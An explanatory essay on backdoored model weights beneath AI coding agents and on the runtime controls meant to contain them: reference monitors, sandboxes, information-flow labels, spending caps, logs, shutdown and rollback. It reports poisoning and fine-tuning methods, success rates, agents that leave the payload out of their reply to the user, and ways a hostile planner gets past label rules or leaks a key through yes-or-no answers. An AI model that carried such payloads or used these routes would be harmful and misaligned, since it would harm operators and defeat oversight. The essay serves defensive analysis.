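# Can runtime controls compensate for untrustworthy model weights beneath an AI agent?

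## How a backdoor in the weights reaches an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and fetch web pages, often for hours with nobody watching each step. The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that training sets. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads source code, so a model may contain a backdoor that its users don't know about. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger, is met. What the backdoor then does is called the payload. Engineers use the same terms for backdoors in chips and ordinary programs, which they have worried about for much longer.

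Whoever runs an agent often has little say over how its weights were made, but a lot of say over everything around the model. They can restrict which commands run, cut the network connection, log each step, or have a person approve the risky ones. These are runtime controls, which are checks or limits that work outside the weights while the agent is running. Researchers have built backdoored agents in the laboratory, and they work rather well, so it is now a practical question how far runtime controls can make up for weights that may carry a backdoor.

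### The agent loop

A language model cannot open a file. It takes in text and puts out text, and an ordinary program, the harness, does the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for coding. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoored coding agents, write the loop in symbols. It runs like this:

1. The harness puts together a context cₖ: the operator's instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request and everything that has happened so far.
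2. The model turns the context into an output, aₖ = f(cₖ), where f stands for the model with its weights. The output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. If the output is a valid call, the harness executes it with the harness's own permissions, which are often the same as the user's. This produces a result oₖ.
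4. The harness appends the call and the result to the context, cₖ₊₁ = cₖ ⊕ (aₖ, oₖ), and the loop starts again. It stops when the model outputs a final message.

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent that has a shell (a command line), a copy of the company's repository and one secret key, which is used to publish new releases. The agent's network access is limited to the site that hosts the company's code and the package index from which the agent downloads libraries. A developer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model outputs a call to run the test, the harness runs it, and the error message goes into the context. The model then outputs an edit, the harness saves it, and the process continues until the test passes.

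A backdoor in the weights leaves this process unchanged. The trigger enters at step 1, in the request or in a file the agent has read. The payload comes out at step 2 as a valid tool call, which the harness executes at step 3 like any other. The harness cannot detect the reason for a call, and a command that reads the key to publish a release can be identical to one that reads it to steal it. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions. In the company's case, the payload might leak the key, insert bad code into the repository or delete the repository entirely.

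Step 4 matters too, because text that enters the context tends to stay there. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted triggers in agents' plans, memories and tool results and tracked them through later steps. With a GPT-based model, the trigger persisted in 44% of the attacks on planning, 78% of those on memory and 60% of those on tools. These attacks mostly left the weights unchanged, so the figures are better evidence about the agent loop than about backdoored models. Still, a control that checks only the newest input may miss a trigger that entered the context earlier.

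### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection is the more familiar attack on agents. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a bug report ("send the key to this address"), the agent reads it, and the model follows it. The instruction has to appear in the input in wording the model can act on, so a filter can at least look for it.

A backdoor puts the instruction in the weights, so the input only has to supply a trigger, which can look harmless. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small command-line agents whose trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The user's own request supplied the path, so no attacker needed to touch the input. The backdoor also worked for paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. To filter out this trigger, an operator would have to remove file paths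 that the agent needs to do its job.

Hu and colleagues also tested a rare string of characters as the trigger. This version is closer to prompt injection, because an attacker has to place the string where the agent will read it. A filter could remove the string, but the operator would first have to know or guess what it is.

### Guarantees and evidence

Claims about runtime controls come in two strengths, and people often mix them up. A guarantee is a statement that holds for every possible output of the model, given stated assumptions about other components. Take the network limit in the example. "The agent can connect only to the code host and the package index, as long as the operating system and the firewall work correctly" is a guarantee, because it stays true even if the model outputs the worst command anyone could write. (It leaves open what the agent sends to those two places.)

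A guarantee's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the network limit, these are the operating system, the firewall and the firewall's list of permitted addresses. The weights are outside the trusted computing base, so the guarantee can hold even if they carry a backdoor. Suppose the company instead has the same model review each command before the harness executes it. This runtime control puts the weights back in the trusted computing base, because any backdoor in them is also in the reviewer.

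Testing produces evidence, which makes a backdoor or a harm less likely but doesn't exclude it. If a trigger turns up in one ordinary task in a million, the probability that 10,000 randomly drawn test tasks all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. An attacker can pick a much rarer trigger. This is why *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists backdoored models among the threats that survive standard functional testing.

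### Ways in

Poisoning the training data is the route that needs the least access, because developers pretrain models on text from the public web, where anybody can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For those largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples) followed the same pattern. Earlier work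 had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make big models harder to poison.

The backdoor in the pretraining experiments only made the models output gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu and colleagues studied the second of these a year later, using a payload that matters for an agent, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models as agents on clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and the file-path trigger, a model with 4 billion weights produced the payload on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned 4-billion models scored 58.5%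 on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

In the 92.7% figure, a prompt counted as a success if the payload appeared in at least one of 32 tries. A rate of 8% per try would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92^32 is about 0.93. The 0.1% of the data was roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with the rare-string trigger, the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run. On this evidence, the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to agents' actions. The rise with model size is more worrying, because the models companies deploy are far larger than 4 billion weights.

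In a malicious fine-tune, which is more direct, the attacker trains an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) a little further and publishes the result on a model hub as an improvement. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a small number of poisoned demonstrations made an agent leak confidential user information with a success rate above 80%. The study also covered base models that already had a backdoor, and poisoned environments from which developers collect training examples. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

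An attacker can also edit a checkpoint by hand, without any training. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such technique, called Lazarus. The downloaded file may also carry a backdoor outside the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one hidden in the chat template, the small program that formats a model's input. This backdoor got past every injection defence that two agent benchmarks offered.

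An insider with write access to the training data, the training code or the stored weights can do any of this without publishing anything. Souly and colleagues mention a milder version, in which an attacker infiltrates the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this attack less than that of poisoning the web.

### Kerkoporta

In a November 2026 study, Syros and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, both small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They tested the models as coding agents in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and the open-source Pi. Of the three payloads, one deleted the agent's working directory, one sent the attacker a copy of every later command, and one let the attacker connect to the machine.

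A backdoor can be judged by its attack success rate and its false-trigger rate. Let f be the model, x a clean input, τ(x) the same input with the trigger added, and p the payload call. The attacker wants the attack success rate, Pr[f(τ(x)) = p], to be close to 1 and the false-trigger rate, Pr[f(x) = p], to be close to 0, because false triggers would expose the backdoor. For their main results, Syros and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harness executed the payload and it had its intended effect.

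On five public repositories not used in training, the stronger versions of the backdoor succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of runs, depending on the model and the payload. Weaker versions succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4%. A further round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the backdoor's success rate on the 4B model from 94.8% to 96.2%, the study's headline figure. The false-trigger rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations and 5% in the other. The user might not notice anything. In one illustrated run, the harness executes the payload alongside a harmless search, and the agent's final reply mentions only the search.

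The backdoored models mostly kept their clean performance, though this was clearer for the smaller one. The 4B model scored above its clean original on a benchmark of terminal tasks (35.6% against 31.0%) and slightly below it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs (40.9% against 42.9%). The 9B model scored below its original on both the terminal tasks (36.5% against 40.9%) and SWE-bench Verified (47.3% against 54.3%). Much of that gap came from runs that hit the time limit. A careful buyer could have noticed the seven-point drop on SWE-bench Verified but might well have dismissed it, since earlier work had found that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data also lowers their scores by about five points.

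The backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the harness. Syros and colleagues trained the backdoor for Claude Code, where it succeeded in 97.0% of runs on the 4B model, compared with 74.0% under Pi and 37.3% under Codex. On the 9B model, the rates were 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%. The researchers also built a version that fires only when the harness offers one particular tool. With that tool present, it succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the 4B model and 95.0% on the 9B. It never succeeded when the tool was absent or under Pi. A company that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore get a clean test result that doesn't apply to the deployment.

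Syros and colleagues left human intervention out of scope, so the percentages apply to agents that work unattended. This favours the attacker, because these models mentioned the trigger openly in their written reasoning and a person who read it would have had a fair chance of catching them. The paper does cite other work in which the reasoning looks benign. The study shows that the harness alone stops very little, but it does not measure how much a well-chosen runtime control would have stopped.

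### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Companies often train a downloaded model further before they deploy it. Cursor, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another developer. This extra training may not remove a backdoor in the original weights.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). Their backdoor, which resembles the theft of the company's key, makes the agent upload a credentials file to an outside server when it encounters a certain comment in the code. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned each model on clean examples of solved software tasks and then applied reinforcement learning on further tasks. They also tried a second version of each model, in which the attacker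 had strengthened the backdoor before release without seeing the developer's data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Version | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Plain backdoor | 8% | 7% |
| 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Plain backdoor | 20% | 20% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Plain backdoor | 7% | 8% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

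All three plain backdoors started at 100%, so clean fine-tuning weakened them considerably. Reinforcement learning then weakened them almost no further. Each figure is based on 100 test prompts, so a change from 7% to 8% is a single prompt and shouldn't be read as a trend. Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a drop any buyer would notice.

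Even the low rates put the company at risk, because a single successful upload can lose a key. If the backdoor fires 7% of the time and the agent meets the trigger thirty times, the chance of at least one upload attempt is 1 − 0.93^30, or about 89%, assuming the occasions are independent.

Other results differ on how much further training weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors. Hu and colleagues saw no such decline with the file-path trigger in their 4-billion-parameter model, where the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor's origin and how firmly it is embedded in the weights seem to matter a good deal, and the developer knows neither. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or different training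 could remove their backdoors completely. For now, clean training is evidence that a backdoor has weakened, and an attacker who expects the training can plan for it.

### Four positions

People who accept this still disagree about what to do first. Some would enforce rules outside the model, in components small enough to check, so that even the worst output cannot cause the most serious harms. Others would first secure the weights, from the training data to the stored file, because an agent with enough permissions to be useful can also do damage within the rules. Others would run several independently made models on the same task and compare their outputs, in the hope that they do not all share one backdoor. And some would inspect the weights for signs of tampering before giving the model access to a shell or credentials.

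## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

An operating system runs uninspected programs fairly safely by restricting which files, memory and network connections each one can use. People who favor enforcing rules outside the model want to treat AI agents the same way. The model can propose any action, but a small deterministic program with no language model in it allows or blocks that action. If this program works, nobody has to determine whether the weights carry a backdoor, because it blocks forbidden tool calls whatever caused them.

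### The reference monitor

The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that one of these people was hostile and could write and run any program. Guards and locked doors couldn't stop this user, who already had a legitimate account. Anderson concluded that the defence had to be in whatever controls the running of programs. A backdoored model with shell access is in much the same position as that user.

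Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the software company's table, the agent's row would have "read" and "write" under the repository and could be blank under the release key.

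A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the monitor can switch it off.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards as the monitor.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

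Anderson showed how a Honeywell operating system failed. It checked which parts of memory a user's program could reach, but suspended the check whenever its own privileged code ran on the user's behalf. Counting this code as part of the monitor didn't fix the design, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson also had little faith in testing a system by hiring people to break in. He argued that if they fail, the system's security is still unknown.

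Three years later, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles, one of which was to permit only what is on a list and refuse everything else by default. A mistake in such a list blocks legitimate work, so somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets an attack through, and people may not notice for years.

### Trinity

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, apply these ideas to language models. Their design, Trinity, has a reference monitor called the Command Gate. Whoever deploys the agent first writes down a finite set of action types, A, along with the kinds of parameters each one takes. For the company, A might contain ReadFile(path), EditFile(path, text), RunTests() and FetchPackage(name, version). The deployer also supplies an authorisation function, σ, which takes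 an action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with what data) and returns either "allow" or "deny". Each action then goes through three steps:

1. Propose: the model outputs a structured request that names an action in A.
2. Decide: a deterministic checker computes σ for that request.
3. Execute: if the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the request into a real tool call. The model never writes the raw call for a privileged tool.

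Under Bhattarai and Vu's theorem, no sequence of model outputs can trigger an action that is outside A or that σ denies, provided that σ is correctly implemented and every action passes through a deterministic gate that contains no language model.

The proof has two cases. If the model's output doesn't parse as an action in A, the adapter receives nothing and nothing runs. If it does parse, the gate computes σ, and nothing runs if the result is "deny". So every action that runs is in A and has received an "allow". The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose its output, so it also covers outputs chosen by an attacker who knows the full policy. Bhattarai and Vu were writing about attackers who plant text in documents, but their theorem applies equally to an attacker who has tampered with the weights.

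*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) extends this kind of argument to whole runs by induction. Let Φ be a condition such as "no file outside the repository has changed". Φ holds at the start. At each step, the monitor either refuses the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or allows it after checking that Φ will still hold. Φ therefore holds after every step, as long as nothing can change the state without passing the monitor.

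The theorem doesn't guarantee that the allowed actions are harmless. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that Trinity does not stop a user who is allowed to send emails from sending harmful ones. In the company's case, EditFile has to be allowed, and an edit can introduce a security hole. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states the same limit for its own monitor, whose guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

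The policy may also target the wrong attacker. One of Trinity's example rules blocks reads of confidential data when the most recent input came from an untrusted source, unless the user confirms. This is sensible against prompt injection, but a backdoor can fire on the developer's own request, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiments with file paths. Because that request is trusted, the rule doesn't apply and the model can read the key. The theorem still holds, since σ returned "allow", but it no longer protects the key.

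### Moving the monitor to the edge of the sandbox

Restricting an agent to a finite list of actions is harder when the agent writes code. Even a seemingly harmless action like RunTests() executes code that the model has just edited, so the model can make it do almost anything. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their action set cannot include unrestricted code execution, but a coding agent would be much less useful without it.

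Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, put the monitor somewhere else. They run the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and check what crosses its boundary. A tool call, a shell command and a script written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same few kinds of file and network operation. Hempel and colleagues assume that the model and everything else inside the boundary may be fully adversarial, and they still get three guarantees:

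- Every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

The trusted computing base consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. If the agent calls a model over the internet, we must also assume that the model's provider isn't working with the attacker, because the connection to the provider doesn't pass through the monitor. A company that runs the weights inside the sandbox can drop this assumption.

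These guarantees give the operator control over every effect, but the operator must still decide which effects to release. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They simulated a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, on 13 kinds of task with 12 tools. They scored harm from 0 to 10 by the worst action that got through, and counted 8 or more as severe.

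| Control | Attacks with any unauthorised effect | Attacks with a severe effect | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Careful checks on arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Permissions tied to the task | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

The last row describes a monitor that permits only what the current task needs and restricts where confidential data can go. The attacks that got past it were permitted actions with bad content, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that checking arguments more thoroughly would not stop these attacks.

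The 0.69 probably makes the monitor look better than it is for coding agents. The score depends on the tool and ignores the content, so writing a file always counts as only 3 out of 10, even though a bad write at a software company could ship a security hole to every customer. The 0% comes from one library of attacks, so it is evidence about this monitor but not a guarantee.

### Information-flow labels

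A monitor that judges each call separately can miss harm spread over several calls. Reading a file is fine, and so is uploading a bug report, but the report may contain a key from the file. Information-flow labels connect the two steps. Each label records how secret a piece of data is and how far its origin is trusted, and it stays with the data as it moves.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES around such labels. The integrity half of a label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). The confidentiality half is L (public), H (secret), or a list of the people who may read the data. *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality half to Bell–LaPadula and the integrity half to Biba, two older models of computer security.

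When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join (⊔) of their labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data (T ⊔ U = U), and combining public and secret data gives secret data (L ⊔ H = H). If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

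Nobody can tell which parts of its context a language model actually used, so FIDES makes the cautious assumption that it used everything. If the conversation so far has label ℓ_h and the list of tools has label ℓ_T, the model's output gets the label ℓ_h ⊔ ℓ_T. The monitor can then enforce two rules before each tool call:

- Trusted action: a consequential call may go ahead only if its label is T.
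- Permitted flow: a call may send data out only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

FIDES can also keep a tool's result in a variable that the planner (the model that chooses tool calls) can pass on without seeing its contents. This stops one untrusted email from making the whole conversation untrusted.

With FIDES's rules switched on, none of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks, succeeded. Against an unprotected agent, 152 did. But the rules also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. When there was no attack, the unprotected agent completed 93.3% of the benchmark's Slack tasks, while FIDES with its rules completed 47.6%.

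### Replacing the planner with an adversary

Costa and colleagues list the language model among the parts they trust. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues also trust the planner's model in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), whose agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. This is reasonable for prompt injection, where the attacker misleads the model through data but does not control its weights. One can test how much the labels protect against backdoored weights by replacing the planner with an adversary that can produce any output, then rechecking the rules.

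The rule on permitted flows holds up well against the adversary. Suppose the adversary has read the release key, which only the company's release server may receive. The label on the conversation now allows only that reader, and so does the label on everything the model outputs afterwards. If the adversary tries to post the key on a public page of the code host, the monitor blocks the post because the public is not on the list of readers. Encrypting the key or spelling it backwards doesn't help, because the label covers the whole output, whatever the text looks like. In their formal treatment, Costa and colleagues represent the model as a deterministic function from inputs to outputs, which also describes a backdoored model with its randomness fixed.

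Costa and colleagues prove only that data cannot flow out directly, so an adversary could still leak a little through its choice of calls (a covert channel). FIDES also lets an operator relax the rules for answers that carry very little information, such as yes or no. If the operator treats such answers as public, a hostile planner can ask 256 yes-or-no questions about a 256-bit key and send out the whole key.

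Secrecy is much weaker in systems that recognise data by its content. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that rewriting a parameter got past the check in *AGATE*, which compares outgoing data with fragments of what the agent has read. Kairos also tracks where values come from when it decides which effects to release, but Hempel and colleagues say this part assumes that the agent doesn't disguise values on purpose. If the agent does, only the three guarantees about the boundary remain.

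The rule on trusted actions fails completely. Suppose a developer's request contains a file path that happens to be the trigger, and the backdoored model outputs a command that deletes the repository. The request, the operator's instructions and the list of tools are all trusted, so the command's label is T ⊔ T = T and the monitor allows it. The label correctly indicates that no untrusted data has entered the conversation, but it doesn't account for the weights, which also affect the output and have no label.

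Secrecy can also fail in Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues allow a tool to send data out if either the action is trusted or the flow is permitted. If the adversary reads the key during a trusted conversation and sends it to a stranger, the flow is forbidden but the action counts as trusted, so the call goes through. Costa and colleagues explain such exceptions by saying that a forbidden flow from a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional", but if the planner has a backdoor, the intention may be the attacker's.

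Prudentia also lets the user endorse a piece of data. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, the user endorses an email containing ten tasks once, and the agent carries out all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but because the user has endorsed only the email, a hostile planner can use the email's trusted status for ten unrelated actions.

*APPA* (2026) leaves the model out of its trusted computing base, and its rules for combining labels hold however the model behaves. But a correctly computed label still describes only the sources that somebody has labelled, so declaring the model untrusted in the threat model is not enough by itself.

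### Labelling the weights

There is a simple repair. It is an inference from Costa and colleagues' definitions, and neither their paper nor Kolluri and colleagues' presents it as a result. The weights are an input to every output, so they should have a label too. Call it ℓ_w. The label of an output then becomes

ℓ_out = ℓ_w ⊔ ℓ_h ⊔ ℓ_T.

If the weights may carry a backdoor, the integrity half of ℓ_w is U. Anything joined with U is U, so every output of the model is untrusted, including its reply to a perfectly trustworthy request. (If the developer trained the model on confidential data, ℓ_w should restrict who can read the outputs as well.)

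Under the rule on trusted actions, the model can now take a consequential action only after something that does not depend on the same weights has endorsed it. A person or a fixed rule that names the exact call would qualify, but a second copy of the model would not, nor would a summary that the model wrote for the person approving the action.

The endorsement should also cover the exact action, as approvals in AGATE do. Each approval applies to one tool with one set of arguments in one session, and it expires after a set time or number of uses. If the model changes the recipient, it needs a new approval. The model's own statement that somebody has approved an action does not count as approval.

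Treating every model output as untrusted would make an agent stop more often to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often this happens and found that basic labels cut the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia cut it by a further factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Much of this reduction comes from letting calls from trusted conversations go ahead, which would no longer happen if every output were untrusted.

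An operator can reduce the number of approvals a coding agent needs by making fewer of its actions consequential. Edits to a throwaway copy of the repository harm nobody until they leave the copy. If the agent works there, it needs approval only for actions that move something out, such as merging code or publishing a release. Most of its steps would then need no approval.

### The company's controls

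The software company can now go through its controls and ask what each one guarantees if the model is an adversary.

A list of permitted tools guarantees that no other tool runs. The sandbox around the tests gives the company more protection, because running the tests means running the model's own code, and the sandbox limits that code to the repository copy and the two permitted sites. The rules for both have to be somewhere the agent can't edit. *Formal Policy Enforcement* excludes from its guarantee any policy that lets an agent change the policy itself, and a list of permitted commands stored in the repository would be such a policy.

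Moving the release key out of the agent's reach does more good than any rule about using it. At the moment the agent can read the key, and anything it reads may end up in an output. The company could instead give the key to a release service, a short program on another machine, and let the agent ask that service to publish a particular version. The key then never enters the context or the sandbox, so the model cannot leak it unless it guesses it, and the company doesn't need to track labels. The agent can still ask the service to publish bad code, so the service should refuse any version that a maintainer hasn't approved, though a maintainer who doesn't review the code carefully may still approve a bad version.

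An agent with permission to spend money also needs a spending cap. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes an agent whose plan contains a single payment, for a bill. The agent pays an attacker first and then pays the bill. A list of permitted tools that includes the payment tool would allow both payments.

Suppose the company lets its agent rent cloud machines for large test runs. Let C be the cap, S the amount spent so far and x the price of the next request. The monitor allows the request only if S + x ≤ C, and adds x to S before the money goes out. Total spending then never exceeds C, whatever the model outputs and however it splits the requests. AGATE has such limits both per call and in total, and a request doesn't qualify if the monitor can't read the amount. The cap limits the size of the loss, but all of C could still go to the attacker.

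A log is reliable if the harness writes it and the agent can't change or delete it. Syros and colleagues' backdoored agent left the payload out of its final message, but a log of its calls would have contained it. A shell command that runs with the harness's permissions can delete the log, so the company should send each entry to another machine before the call runs.

The log shows what the agent requested and what the monitor decided. It doesn't show why the agent made a request, because any explanation in it comes from the model. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that keeps such records and states that the harness offers no formal guarantee of safety. A log doesn't prevent harmful actions, but the company can use it to identify which releases to withdraw and which keys to replace.

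Shutdown gives a strong guarantee because a model runs only when the harness calls it. If a switch outside the sandbox stops the harness, ends every process in the virtual machine and cancels the agent's credentials, no further tool call can run, even if the model's last output was a plan to avoid being switched off. But shutdown does not stop what the agent has already set up outside the sandbox, such as a scheduled job on the code host. It can also come too late, since somebody has to notice a problem before using the switch, and a payload can delete the working directory in one call.

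Rollback helps with this because it works after the damage. Kairos applies file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and it holds some outgoing requests while the agent carries on. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a setup guide makes the agent install a script that runs at every commit. The monitor can't determine whether the script is harmless, so it holds the change while the agent continues. When the script tries to send out a private key at the next commit, the monitor blocks the request, and the script never reaches the real repository. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to each operation.

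A language model, by default, or a person must still decide on changes that Kairos's written policy doesn't settle. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse all such changes instead, it completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 85.1% otherwise. Rollback guarantees that the company can fully restore a deleted repository copy, but it cannot recall a request already sent or a release that customers have already downloaded.

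## The case that trust must begin with the weights

A reference monitor is a program, and somebody may have tampered with it or with the firewall or operating system it relies on. People who want to secure the weights first therefore think an operator should know where any component came from before relying on rules about what it may do. They worry most about the weights because nobody can read them.

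They also argue, more practically, that no list of permitted actions can stop a backdoored model from hiding a security hole in an edit. The software company would therefore like some assurance that the model has no backdoor.

### A trap door in Multics

In 1972 and 1973, two US Air Force officers tried to break into Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Karger and Schell (1974) reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* that they got in and then planted "trap doors", an older name for backdoors.

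Karger and Schell hid a trapdoor in a routine that checks device names. After doing its normal work, the altered routine compared 72 bits of memory with a built-in password. If they matched, the caller could read or change any word in the most privileged part of the system. The chance that 72 random bits would match is one in 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21), so no tester would have triggered the trapdoor by accident. The source code, which people write and read, showed nothing unusual because Karger and Schell had changed only the executable, which the machine runs.

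Recompiling the routine from its source would have removed the trap door. The people who planted it had first put one in a different routine, and moved it when they learned that routine was due for recompilation. An obvious defence is therefore to recompile everything regularly.

Karger and Schell explained how an attacker could get around this too, by tampering with the compiler, the program that translates source code into executables. The tampered compiler could detect when it was compiling the core of Multics and add a trap door. Because the Multics compiler was written in the language it compiled, it could also detect its own source and put the same tampering into the next compiler. Karger and Schell didn't build this version, but they estimated it would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, an amount a foreign government could easily afford.

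The attacker also did not need access to the victim's computer. Karger and Schell's *Thirty Years Later* (2002) describes a disarmed trap door that they planted on a development system at MIT. The manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

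### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built the compiler attack and described it in a lecture on accepting the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which turned out to be Karger and Schell's report. The lecture builds up the attack in three stages:

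1. A program can print its own source code. Thompson's example stores most of its text as data and prints that data in two forms. It can also carry any amount of extra code, which it reproduces along with the rest.
2. A compiler can contain knowledge that is missing from its source. C programmers write \n for a new line, and the C compiler's source handles this with a rule that amounts to "for \n, output \n". The actual character number appears only in the executable, which got it from the previous executable. To add \v, for a vertical tab, Thompson wrote the number 11 in the source, compiled it and installed the result. The source could then say "for \v, output \v", and the 11 was no longer in it.
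3. A compiler can pass on an attack in the same way. Thompson added two pieces of code to the C compiler. One recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the real one. The other recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces, using the trick from the first stage. Thompson compiled this version, installed it and deleted both pieces from the source.

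Reading a compiler's source doesn't help if the attack is in its executable. Let c(s, X) be the executable that compiler X produces from source s. Let s be the clean source of the C compiler and A the executable with the attack. Then c(s, A) = A, because A puts the attack back whenever it compiles s. An executable H without the attack also reproduces itself, so c(s, H) = H. A user who reads every line of s and then rebuilds the compiler gets back the executable they started with, and can't tell from this whether it is A or H.

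The executable does contain the attack, but inspecting it may not help either. Schneier (2006) recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson also rigged the disassembler, which turns an executable back into readable instructions.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He used the C compiler only as an example, and expected the same attack to be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as processor microcode.

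Thompson's real attack eventually failed. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that his compiler had a bug that made it one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The victims, another group at Bell Labs, noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-copying part. Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found. A more careful attacker would have checked that the compromised compiler produced an exact copy of itself when it compiled the compiler's source code.

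Attackers have since used simpler versions against real targets. In the 2015 XcodeGhost attack, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools unknowingly put malicious code into their apps. The security firm FireEye estimated that the attack affected more than 4,000 apps. XcodeGhost didn't copy itself into new compilers, but it infected apps even though the developers' own source code was clean.

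*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, applies Thompson's argument to neural networks. It argues that weights are a program people can't read, and that anyone who can write to them can add a backdoor, even to a model that its developers have otherwise made safe. The comparison is fair, and weights are in one respect worse than Thompson's compiler, because they never had a readable source.

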